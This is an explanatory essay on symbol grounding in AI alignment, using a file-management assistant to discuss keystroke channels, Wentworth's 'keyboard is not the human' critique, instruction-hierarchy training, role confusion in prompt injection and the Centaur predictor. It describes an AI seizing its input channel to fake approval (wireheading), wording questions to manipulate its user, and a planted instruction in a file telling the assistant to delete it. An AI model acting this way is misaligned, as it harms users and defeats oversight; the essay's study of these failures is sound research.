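# Symbol grounding in AI alignment: why a dedicated keystroke channel does not tell an AI what a human wants

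## What it takes for an AI to aim at what a human wants

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. A recurring difficulty is a version of the symbol grounding problem. Symbol grounding means connecting an internal symbol or pattern to the thing in the world it should stand for, such as the word "cat" to cats, or a pattern of activity in a neural network to a person's wish to keep a file. A designer who wants an AI to serve a person's wants needs such a connection, because the designer can state the AI's goal only in terms of something inside the machine, and that something has to represent what the person wants.

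Suppose a person types "clear out the old drafts" to an AI assistant that manages her files. She wants to free up some space and make the folder easier to navigate, but she doesn't want to lose the March draft, the oldest file there, which a colleague filled with comments. Her keystrokes don't include this information. One proposal gives the AI a dedicated keyboard input and treats every keystroke on it as the person's deliberate action. How much this helps depends on how the AI represents her, her files and her wishes.

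### A store of unlabelled patterns

A world model is an AI's learned internal model of how its observations arise and what will happen next. Early AI programs had hand-written models instead. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. SHRDLU moved virtual blocks, cones and balls in response to typed English. Its code fixed what "block", "red" and "move" corresponded to, and included axioms such as that no two blocks can be in the same place at once. Anyone who wanted to give SHRDLU a goal about red blocks would have known which line of the program to refer to.

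A modern neural network has no such line. It consists of many connected nodes, and training adjusts the numerical strength of the connections until the network predicts its data well. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. It estimates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and training adjusts the connections to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers. But the individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name, and Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a large trained network as a black box, with no explicit rules to inspect.

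Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI. *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2024, describes a learning algorithm that starts from nothing and builds up a vast number of entries of the form "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". None of the entries is labeled "human" or "wants". A designer may know roughly what type of thing a pattern is, since one region of the system might deal with sound and another with vision, but Byrnes thinks this is much too coarse. If Jun tells you that Xiu finds you cute, you react quite differently than if Jun tells you that Fang does, yet the two thoughts consist of the same kinds of data. Likewise, "she wants the March draft kept" and "she wants the March draft gone" would consist of much the same kinds of data in the file assistant, which has to tell them apart to do its job.

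Byrnes offers this as an account of the brain and of future AI that works like one, which he considers rather different from today's language models. But ordinary neural networks are also black boxes, so their internal patterns lack labels whether or not future AI works like the brain. Language models process the words "human" and "want", which gives designers a starting point that a system learning from raw video would lack. Someone still has to show which internal patterns those words connect to, and how reliably.

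A designer could write an entry labelled "human" into the assistant's model by hand, with a formula for how humans choose, but the entry may not work as intended once the assistant learns more. The assistant may build a better model of its user from new, unlabelled patterns and not use the entry. Or it may apply the entry too widely, for example by treating a script that saves files on a schedule as a human whose wishes count.

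Many of the patterns in a world model are latent variables, which are quantities that the model infers but never observes directly. People use them constantly. If a friend comes home, answers in single words and shuts a cupboard too hard, you might infer that she is annoyed. You can't observe her annoyance directly, but it explains both the short answers and the cupboard door, and it predicts that this is a bad moment to ask for a favour. Wants are latent in the same way. The assistant observes keystrokes and must infer their hidden causes, and a learning algorithm may not divide up those causes as a person would.

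### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the "symbol grounding problem" in challenging the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, that explicit rules combine purely by the tokens' shape. People can interpret the whole system as being about something, but the interpretation is in their heads, just as the meaning of a book is in its reader's head. Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself.

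Harnad's example is having to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. You look up the characters for "zebra" and find the characters for "horse" and "stripes", and when you look those up, you find more characters. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round. If you already speak another language, the task is difficult. Cryptologists have done something very similar with ancient scripts, but they could draw on a first language and their knowledge of the world. If you have no first language, Harnad thinks the task is impossible, and he considers this the actual position of a purely symbolic model of the mind. He adds in a footnote that even having the entire body of Chinese literature would not help you.

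Harnad proposed grounding symbols in sensory input. The system forms analog copies of what reaches its sensors and learns which features reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse with them. It uses those features to detect horses, and the name "horse" is attached to that detector. Once "stripes" has a detector too, the system can take "zebra" to mean "horse and stripes", and in principle it could recognise its first zebra on sight. Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural candidate for learning the features.

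Philosophers have neither agreed on what the symbol grounding problem is nor solved it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) examines rival formulations by Luciano Floridi and Luc Steels and proposes its own. Gregoromichelaki (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, treats the problem as part of the question of whether symbols need a link to the external world at all. Harnad conceded that, strictly speaking, grounding is a problem for models of cognition and not for AI in general. If an ungrounded program does everything its makers ask, they have no reason to require that its symbols have meaning of their own.

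### The designers' side of the problem

Harnad's learner has no access to the world, but a modern AI may have some connection to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate his problem for neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than the symbols older programs used. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing it is about. They propose that some language models already have it. The best candidates are those tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its outputs. Such models would have the right causal and historical relations to the world even if they had never processed an image or controlled a body.

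This contradicts Harnad's footnote about Chinese literature fairly directly, and it rests on a contested philosophical theory of what makes an internal state be about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière also decline to claim that the models understand anything. For alignment, though, it matters little who is right. Even if the file assistant contains a state that tracks, reliably and for the right causal reasons, whether its user cares about a given file, that state is unlabeled among an enormous number of others, and the designers cannot tell which one it is.

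So in the alignment version it is the designers who hold the unreadable dictionary. Their position resembles that of Harnad's second-language learner, for whom the task was difficult and not impossible: they have a language and a lifetime of experience to match the entries against. They can also experiment, which no student of a dead script could do. They can feed the network a chosen input and watch which patterns respond. On the other hand, the cryptologist can assume that the ancient scribes divided the world up roughly as people do now. The designers cannot count on this, because the AI's ontology, the set of objects and properties in terms of which its model describes the world, may not match the human one. (Researchers call the task of saying what a person's own latent variables correspond to in the world, or in another model, the pointers problem.)

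Harnad's concession does not help here, because the assistant's makers want to define its goal in terms of one of its patterns, and to do that they need to be able to read the patterns. For most other purposes, it would be enough for the assistant to perform well, even if nobody could read them.

### Having a concept, finding it, and acting on it

It helps to separate three questions: whether the AI has the concept of what the human wants, whether the designers can identify that concept among the AI's other concepts, and whether the concept directs what the AI does.

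In *Alignment By Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks whether ordinary deep learning might produce aligned AI without special effort. He first considers whether a sufficiently powerful unsupervised learner (a system that learns from raw data without labels) will "learn human values", and what that would even mean. He put the chance of the whole route working at about 10%, so he clearly did not think that answering this question would settle the rest. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) treats identifying the right concept inside the AI and putting it in control as separate tasks. Researchers would look through the AI's internal concepts for a good target, then redirect the AI's search, the machinery by which it finds plans, towards that target. He expects that even looking for the target will first require a better theory of agency and abstraction, along with interpretability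 methods that work and generalise robustly.

Suppose the file assistant deletes the March draft. It may have no concept of a draft that matters to someone, and have chosen the file with the oldest date. Or it may have an excellent model of how upset its user will be, and have deleted the file anyway because its goal is to free as much space as possible. The user loses the draft either way, but more data about people would help only in the first case. In the second, the assistant is like a swindler, who may understand a victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do. A capable AI will probably learn some model of human wants for the same reason it learns a model of chemistry, because the model improves its predictions. We can't infer the AI's goals from the fact that it has such a model.

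Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. An assistant that has kept the right files for months may have a goal that depends on what its user wants, or one that depends on whether a file contains comments. Both goals fit its behaviour if the files she wanted to keep have so far been the ones with comments. Unless the designers can identify the pattern that drives the deletions, they will find out which goal it has only when she wants to delete a commented file or keep an uncommented one.

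It is also unclear what sort of concept a want is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. People predict a colleague's next email this way, by considering what she wants and what she thinks is going on, rather than the physics of her brain. They also describe the things around her in terms of her aims. A file system contains names, sizes and dates, but "old draft" is a category for someone who writes, revises and at some point has finished with a text. To understand her request, an AI therefore has to describe the files, too, in terms of what she might do with them or want from them. If its model of the disk lacked such human categories, a single added entry for "her wants" would have nothing suitable to refer to.

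Accurate prediction does not guarantee that an AI will take the intentional stance, since a powerful enough model might predict her typing in a different way. There is also disagreement about whether the stance reveals anything inside the system it describes. Harnad points out that one can interpret a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", although no part of the thermostat represents that rule. He likewise says that behaviour people can interpret as purposeful need not be purposeful, and he refers the reader to Dennett for the opposite view. A designer can probably leave that dispute open, but cannot assume that the AI's model contains a single distinct entry matching the phrase "what she wants".

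### From keystrokes to wants

A designer who wants to start with keyboard input and build an assistant that aims at what its user wants can consider the following steps. If the designer only makes the assistant act on predicted typing, they have stopped before completing these steps and have no account of what the user wants.

1. Declare the keyboard a privileged channel, an input that by construction carries the user's deliberate actions.
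2. Train a model on that channel until it gives a probability for what she would type next in any given situation. This is a model of the human policy.
3. Act on those predictions directly, by doing what she would do or what she would approve of.
4. Infer from the predicted typing what she is trying to bring about, such as a tidy folder that still contains the March draft.
5. Find what "folder", "draft" and "tidy", as she means them, refer to in the assistant's own world model.
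6. Use language, hers and other people's, to connect her words with the assistant's patterns and with the files themselves.
7. Attach the assistant's motivation to the pattern that these steps have picked out, so that it acts for the sake of what she wants and does not merely predict it.

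## Marking a keyboard as the human's voice

The keystroke proposal came out of a 2021 exchange between Byrnes and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, about a plan she had published in 2018, "The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda". In one part of the plan, an AI deduces a human's values by watching her pursue them. Byrnes imagined a robot in a kitchen, watching someone soak lentils. Before the robot could give the cook's deliberate actions any special status, someone would have to find those actions among the robot's unlabelled patterns. Byrnes didn't think there was a straightforward way to solve this symbol-grounding problem reliably.

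Kosoy suggested having human actions enter the system through specific channels, such as a person's Facebook posts. Byrnes then replaced his kitchen example with one in which the human sits at a computer. The AI has a special input for her keystrokes, and the designers treat each one as her deliberate action, so nobody has to search the world model for her actions. Supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers, can then produce a probabilistic model of what she would type next in any real or imagined situation. This seemed to Byrnes to avoid the problem he had raised with the kitchen example.

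After that he found the plan hazy, because he didn't know how to get from a probabilistic model of keystrokes to the more abstract question of what the human wants. Anyone can check a prediction about the next key, but when the designers ask what caused the typing, they again have only unlabelled patterns to work with. Kosoy proposed using a mathematical definition of goal-directedness to derive the person's goals from her behaviour, but warned that this might require knowing what she would do in situations the AI never sees. Kosoy's later status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes what it calls a hypothesised protocol, designed to learn a user's values reliably and act on them.

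### What the declaration settles

The designers know which wire comes from the keyboard, or which line of the program receives its signals, so they can record each keystroke with whatever the AI could observe just before it and use each pair as a training example. To get comparable data from the kitchen, someone would have to mark in the video where the cook reached for the salt and where she knocked it over. The keyboard needs no such work, and a few emails yield thousands of examples. The keyboard input also stays in place as the AI learns, unlike a hand-written entry for "human", because it sits outside the world model and doesn't depend on how the AI divides up the world.

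Marking a keyboard as the human's voice settles which events count as the human's actions, but not who caused them. Suppose a woman types "clear out the old drafts" to her file assistant. Autocorrect may have changed a word, or a colleague may have finished the sentence. She may also have typed "delete everything" first, then changed her mind and erased it, and the channel would have recorded that rejected command as her deliberate action too. None of this is a problem for a predictor, because it only has to predict what arrives on the channel, including rejected commands and autocorrected words. It becomes a problem when someone treats the record as evidence of what she wants.

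The record also omits her reasons. She could type the same five words because the disk is full, because her manager told her to tidy up, or to see whether the assistant is working. Nor does the declaration connect "old drafts" to any particular files. The assistant knows for certain where the words entered the machine, but it can't infer from this whether they refer to the March draft.

### The cat on the keys

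Wentworth criticised this kind of setup in a 2019 essay, *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*. He imagined an AI that communicates with its operator by screen and keyboard and tries to work out what the operator wants from the typing. Under the heading "The Keyboard is Not The Human", he listed three ways this could fail. The AI might seize control of the keyboard, deliberately or by accident. A cat might occasionally walk across the keys without the AI realising that the input isn't from the human. Or the developers might add a filter for cat input that also removes some confusing but important input from the human.

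An AI whose goal refers to the channel has a reason to seize the keyboard. If the file assistant's goal is for the word "thanks" to arrive from the keyboard as often as possible, writing "thanks" directly into the keyboard's input is faster and more reliable than tidying folders. Researchers call it wireheading when a system secures the signal that was supposed to measure success and neglects the thing being measured.

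The filter is the most instructive case, I think it is fair to say, because it looks like the obvious repair.

To build it, the developers need a way to tell the woman's input from the cat's. They can't use the channel for this, because they have declared everything on it to be hers. They have to specify what her typing looks like or detect her presence at the desk, and either way they are again trying to identify a human and her actions in the world. A filter that looks for well-formed sentences would probably discard "NO nto march", typed in a panic as the wrong file disappears.

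Wentworth concluded that you can't point to anything that contains all of a person's output and nothing else. People are physical parts of the world they act on, so they lack the clean boundary, with defined inputs and outputs, that most theories of agency assume between an agent and its environment. Voice recognition would be slightly better than a keyboard but would eventually meet similar trouble. He also ruled out having the AI stay uncertain about where the true output channel is and gather evidence, because he held that there is no such channel to find.

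A commenter on *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* diagnosed the problem differently, arguing that designers can always create a channel but can't create one that nobody can hack or modify. They therefore can't assume that its content comes only from a certain source. On this view, the remedy is better security. A locked office and a fingerprint reader would keep the cat out and make it harder for a colleague to pose as the woman.

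This seems right about the cat and at least partly right about the seized keyboard. But even a perfectly secure keyboard misses what the woman doesn't type, such as "wait, not that one" said aloud while her hands are off the keys. Security also doesn't help if the AI changes the person. Wentworth pointed out that an AI could alter a human in ways no camera would show, from drugging them to replacing them entirely. Kosoy also saw that someone might hijack a channel, and added that even a robust way of pointing to the human brain would leave the possibility of "hacking" the human. In a milder case, the assistant could word its questions so that the woman nearly always answers yes, even though every keystroke would be authentic.

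Even so, Wentworth's general claim sets a higher standard than many designs need. A doctor can learn a great deal from what a patient says, even though speech is only part of the patient's output and other people influence it. An incomplete and slightly contaminated channel can still provide good evidence about a person. It becomes dangerous when the AI's goal is about the channel itself, because the AI then has no reason to correct for the contamination.

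### Whether common sense would handle it

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied in the essay's comments that he expected developers to build machine learning systems with common sense, because useful tasks require it. He thought common sense already deals with most of the difficulties on Wentworth's list. A person who sees gibberish on the screen and a cat on the desk doesn't wonder what the gibberish means. Shah thought developers would still have to make sure that the AI uses its common sense when it interprets instructions and that it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

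He gave a reason to expect ordinary training to produce common sense. Suppose someone says "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce", and a system has to predict how many packets are in the bag. It will do better if it knows that people exaggerate. He also noted that toddlers are often too literal, which suggests that people learn common sense. He saw no obvious reason why an algorithm couldn't learn it too.

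Wentworth thought an AI would learn the parts of common sense that help with almost any goal, but he suspected that those parts wouldn't be enough to handle human values. In his cat example, the keyboard suddenly produces random symbols, and the common-sense response is to ignore them. But if the AI's objective explicitly refers to the keyboard, the AI has no reason to care about the human's input more than about random input, so it wouldn't apply that common sense.

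Shah agreed about that kind of AI and called the point almost a tautology. He hoped to train a different kind by having people approve or disapprove of how it carried out instructions. Such a system might learn to predict what a person would think of an action and choose accordingly. Wentworth objected that the most accurate predictor would simulate a human at a keyboard, including the keyboard's faults. Shah thought training was unlikely to produce anything so complicated. He presented this as an empirical prediction, conceded that nobody could know in advance that the approach would work, and did not claim that it would keep working however capable the AI became. Wentworth accepted all of that.

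By the end, the two held similar views. Two file assistants could both know what a cat is and still have different goals. One aims to receive "thanks" on the channel, even if the cat typed it. The other tries to do what the woman would approve of, and ignores the cat. Today's chat assistants resemble the second, at least in easy cases, since they will usually ask what you meant if you send a row of random letters. That is some support for Shah's prediction, though a system could behave this way without having a goal that refers to the person.

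### The user role in chat models

Chat assistants also contain a working version of the declared channel. A language model receives its input as a single sequence of text, and the software around it inserts special markers to show where each part came from. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of message: system messages, which contain the application developer's rules and descriptions of the available tools; user messages, which contain what the end user enters; the model's own outputs; and the outputs of tools, such as search results. OpenAI has since added a developer message, which ranks between system and user messages.

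Byrnes's keyboard channel was a source of data about one person, whereas chat developers use role markers, which indicate where text entered the system, to decide whose instructions prevail. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority over the model's behaviour, which derives from how far the designer trusts its source.

Models did not follow this ranking on their own. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. In their example, an email assistant opens a message containing an instruction to forward the entire inbox, and complies. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

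To fix this, they trained the model to follow the ranking, using two kinds of example. In the first kind, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked one. They split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second kind, in which the instructions conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't answer that way.

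They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became somewhat more likely to ignore or refuse harmless requests.

One of Wallace and colleagues' training examples shows that text in the user message may not be an instruction to follow. The system message is a request for the main verbs in some sentences. The user message is a statement that the model is now a greeting bot and should output only a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", the verbs in that statement. For applications that process text in this way, Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers put the task in the system message and the text in the user message.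 In a summarising tool, the user role may therefore contain an article by someone who has never heard of the tool, while in a chat window it contains a person's request. Both have the same marker, so the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether it is reading a command or text to process.

### Training the ranking harder

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for resolving conflicts formally. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in order of rank (system, developer, user, tool), and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that role i's instructions allow. Then

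Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each role narrows what the model may do, but the model disregards a role's instructions if they would rule out everything the higher-ranked roles permit.

To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, wrote simple high-ranking instructions, such as including the word "kiwi" or using a particular output format. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages to make the first model break those instructions, and revised them based on which ones worked. A short program checked each answer, and reinforcement learning made passing answers more likely. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, for instance by giving the model a password and telling it that the password was not confidential.

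After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went along, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The results for particular pairs of roles were uneven, and the model's ordinary conversation suffered a little:

| Test of GPT-5-Mini | Before training | After training |
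| --- | --- | --- |
| System and user instructions conflict | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer and user instructions conflict | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System and developer instructions conflict | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) continues this line of work. It takes two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce one response that follows the first instruction and one that follows the second. The two responses then serve as training data about which to prefer.

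These are substantial gains in ranking channels. Guo and colleagues chose tasks that are easy to follow and that a program can grade, and left out ambiguous ones, because a model in training can learn to exploit a grader that relies on judgement. This is a sensible way to isolate the skill they wanted to train, but it also means that a high score on their own tasks shows that the model included "kiwi" when an unambiguous system message told it to.

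Even a perfect ranking would miss some conflicts with what the human wants. Suppose the March draft in the file assistant example contains a line telling any software that tidies the folder to delete the file. The assistant reads the line through a tool, so the line has the lowest rank. But it doesn't conflict with anything the woman typed, because she asked the assistant to clear out old drafts and March is the oldest. Read literally, the formula keeps the instruction, since some responses satisfy both it and her request. The instruction conflicts only with her wish to keep the draft, which she never typed.

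A stricter rule has the opposite defect. Wallace and colleagues assumed that every instruction found while browsing or using a tool is illegitimate, and trained their model to respond as though it were absent. That would protect the draft from the planted line, but her colleague may have written "please keep this until I've merged my changes" in one of the comments, and the assistant would ignore that too, although she would certainly want it to pay attention. Both lines come from the same file through the same tool, so to treat them differently the assistant has to consider what she wants, and no fixed ranking of sources can do that for it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* criticises existing methods for relying on a few role labels that developers fix during training. More levels would let the assistant rank a trusted colleague above an unknown author, but it would still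 need to judge which of the colleague's remarks matter to this request.

### Text in the wrong role

All of this assumes that the model can identify the role of each piece of text. The software around the model inserts markers to label the roles, but the model has to learn what the markers mean, just as it learns everything else about text. It may instead learn to respond to something else that usually appears with them.

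*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers evidence that a model relies more on style than on markers to identify who is speaking. The researchers used probes, which estimate from a network's internal activity how it represents something, to track the role a model assigned to each piece of a harmless conversation about growing tomatoes. They compared versions with correct markers, with no markers, and with everything marked as the user's. Text that sounded like an assistant produced the same internal representation as arbitrary text inside assistant markers. When style and markers conflicted, the model's internal representation matched the style.

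Training can improve how models behave in such cases. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini on lower-ranked messages that contained an imitation system message, a form of attack they had kept out of training, and the trained model resisted much better than before. It may now rely on the real markers, or it may have learned to reject text that claims authority. In the second case, it would still be exposed to text that makes no such claim and simply sounds like the user. A planted line in the March draft might then work best if it copied the way the woman types, in short, lower-case phrases without a "please".

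## Training a model to predict what the human types

A keyboard record can be poor evidence of what a person wants and still be excellent training data. The designers want a model, q, to learn the human policy P(k | h, s), which is the probability that a person types key k next, given the history h of earlier keys and the rest of the situation s, such as the prompt on the screen. Nobody can observe P directly, so the designers train q on a long list of keys that people typed to match P as closely as possible.

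They score the model with the cross-entropy loss, which language model developers also use. When a key arrives, the loss is −ln q(k | h, s), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that key. This is 0 if the model was certain of the key, about 0.05 if it gave the key a probability of 0.95, and about 3 if it gave it 0.05. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.) Training lowers the average over all the keys in the record. Over many occasions of the same situation, the average comes to

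−Σ P(k) ln q(k) = −Σ P(k) ln P(k) + Σ P(k) ln [P(k) / q(k)],

where each sum runs over all the possible keys. The sum containing only P measures how unpredictable the typing is, and no model can reduce it. The sum that compares P with q, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if q gives every key its true probability. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the true distribution of keys.

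The loss depends on the model only through its output probabilities. A variable inside the model that means "she wants this file gone" lowers the loss if it improves those probabilities, but any other variable that improves them equally lowers the loss just as much. The designers therefore can't rely on the loss to favour the variable they care about.

### Two explanations of a "y"

Suppose the file assistant shows the prompt "Delete old files?" whenever the disk is nearly full, and its user answers "y" 95% of the time and "n" the rest. The lowest possible loss on this prompt is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.199 nats. A model that gives "y" a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.215, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.240.

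One model might reach 0.199 with a hidden variable for whether she wants the files gone, which is true 95% of the time and leads her to type "y". Another might also predict 0.95 and reach 0.199 with a hidden variable for whether she wants the prompt to disappear, because she is busy and "y" is the quickest way to dismiss it. A simple tally of past answers does equally well and has no variable for wants. Ten thousand more answers to the same prompt would give the designers a more precise estimate of the 95%, but would not help them tell which explanation was right.

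If the user wants the files gone, the assistant could reasonably start deleting them without asking. If she only wants the prompt gone, deleting the files without asking would be a disaster, and the assistant should ask less often or buy more storage.

A person watching her might notice that she answers within a third of a second and conclude that she never reads the question. The loss makes use of that clue only if it helps to predict the next key. The designers could also change the prompt to "Keep old files?" Someone who wants the files gone would now type "n", whereas someone dismissing prompts would probably go on typing "y". So the two explanations are distinguishable in principle, but only with data from a situation in which they predict different keys. Someone has to think of both explanations and arrange that situation. (Inferring what a person values from a whole range of her actions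 is a research field of its own, with its own difficulties.)

### The cat's share of the distribution

Now suppose the cat produces 2% of the strings that arrive in answer to the prompt, all gibberish, and the woman produces the other 98% as before. The true distribution on the channel is then 93.1% "y", 4.9% "n" and 2% gibberish. If we count all gibberish as a single outcome, a model that matches these figures has a loss of 0.293 nats.

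A model that described the woman perfectly would have a much higher loss. If it gave gibberish a probability of one in a million because she never types it, its loss would be about 0.471. Nearly all of the extra loss comes from the rare occasions when the cat walks across the keys. Training would therefore move the model away from describing the woman accurately and towards describing everything typed on the keyboard, including what the cat types. This makes the name "human policy" slightly misleading.

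With a camera, the assistant could predict the typing even better. The best predictor would raise the probability of gibberish when the cat is on the desk and lower it when the woman is alone, so it would probably contain some internal pattern that distinguishes the two. That could help a designer who found the pattern and knew what it was. But the model would use the pattern to predict the cat's typing as well as the woman's, and nothing in the training would indicate that hers is the typing that matters.

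### Below the level of people and desires

So far, a variable for what the human wants has been no worse for prediction than the alternatives. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that it would be worse with enough data and computing power. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), a response to Armstrong's plan for learning human values, he writes that values show up only at an intermediate level of abstraction. A description of someone's biology is too detailed to contain them, and statistics about a whole population are too coarse. An AI scored only on prediction will be under pressure to model people at a less abstract level.

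The woman's wish to keep the March draft helps a model predict that she will type "keep the march draft", but not that she will type "drfat", which depends on the timing of her fingers, or leave out a letter because a key is sticking. Cross-entropy penalizes a model as much for an unexpected typo as for an equally unexpected decision. Once a model has captured her decisions about as well as it can, the remaining improvements come from modelling her fingers, her tiredness and the hardware. A model with practically unlimited resources could predict the keys from her nerves and muscles, and at that level there may be no single thing that corresponds to a wish.

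Steiner makes the same point about a trip to the gym in *The AI is the model*, another essay from 2019. He says he can want to go to the gym only in terms of a description of the world that has human categories such as "gym". This description is more abstract than the world model with which an AI predicts best, and he says he does not want a specific state of that model.

A commenter on Steiner's response to Armstrong found all this far too confident, and wrote that it sounds great if the AI has found a good way to express a person's values in lower-level terms. Steiner replied that the level of description matters when circumstances change. Someone who says she wants to stay healthy doesn't specify what each organ should do. Today, an AI might act the same way whether it had learned her general goal or an organ-by-organ description of health. But if technology someday lets people replace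 their organs, she might happily become a cyborg, and an AI that had learned the organ-by-organ description would try to stop her.

The commenter also objected that the argument proves too much. Human brains encode the world differently, yet people who visit a foreign country can learn the locals' values reasonably well. Steiner accepted part of this. He said that people who agree on all the everyday cases can still end up far apart on trolley problems or visions of utopia. He suspects that someone who learns a foreigner's values well enough to apply them in new situations has learned the foreigner's concepts, partly by talking. Someone who saw only a snippet of the foreigner's behaviour would do a lot worse, and Steiner thinks many schemes for learning values put the AI in that position.

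A more practical reply is that a real model has a limited number of connections, so it can't predict an email by simulating the writer's nerves. It has to compress, and "she is annoyed and wants this finished by five" compresses a great deal of that detail. People presumably think in terms of beliefs and desires for the same reason. On this view, limits on computing power would push a model towards high-level concepts and keep it using them.

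Steiner grants that people may take the intentional stance because it is efficient, but he doubts that it is the only efficient choice. People's psychological theories have changed over history, so at least that much variation is possible. European physicians once attributed a low mood to an excess of black bile, and could still predict that a melancholy patient would stay in bed. An AI might settle on some other scheme that no human culture has used. A file assistant could divide its user's behaviour into "tidying mode" and "hoarding mode" and predict her typing very well, yet have no variable for which files she would be sorry to lose.

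The practical reply seems to defeat the strongest version of the argument, at least for any system that someone could build soon. But it still leaves the designers with a high-level concept that may only resemble the human one. The two concepts would agree on most of the training data, since otherwise the loss would be higher, but they might differ in the unusual cases where the designers most need the human concept.

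The commenter expected better machine learning to solve this, because any advanced AI will have to generalise well. He also suggested having the system find every reasonable generalisation, construct examples on which they disagree, and ask the human about those, as the "Keep old files?" prompt does on a smaller scale. Steiner answered that "generalising well" can mean several things. A model may predict new cases of the kind it trained on, or it may extend a pattern beyond them, as when a system that has learned to convert the numbers 0 to 20 into binary has to convert 33. He thought most of the field was working on the first kind of generalisation, and that progress on it would not be enough for a system to convert 33. He also thought that people can't reliably tell an AI what they value through a text channel, even when the AI prompts them.

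### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Its training data, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* presents each participant's session as ordinary text. In one experiment, for example, the participant has to learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. The text describes how leafy and branchy a tree is, gives the key the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and reports the resulting points. Double angle brackets enclose the participant's choice. Most of the experiments involve button presses, and the paper's project page recommends that users describe new experiments in terms of button presses too.

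The brackets do for Centaur what the privileged channel does for the file assistant, since they mark which parts of the record are human actions. Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, and added a small set of adjustable connections amounting to 0.15% of its size. They computed the cross-entropy loss only on the human responses, so the model gained nothing by predicting the instructions or the points. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, write out this kind of loss for a later model:

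L(θ) = −Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σᵢ ln p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x for the material before the session, and y for the text of the session. The index i runs only over the marked actions. This is the keystroke loss in different notation.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of training. It predicted these participants' choices better than cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, in all but one of the experiments they compared. They also tested it on experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third option to a gambling task that normally has two, and another tested logical reasoning, a subject they had deliberately left out of training.

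| Average loss per choice (lower is better) | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. This improvement over a wide range of tasks shows that marking actions and minimising cross-entropy can produce a good general predictor of human choices.

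Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to look for an explanation of how people choose between two products, each rated by four experts. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to suggest one, and it proposed that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule fit the data much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which brought the score to 71.7. The new formula is short, readable and predicts as well as Centaur, but the matching scores don't show whether Centaur computes anything like it.

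### Removing the instructions

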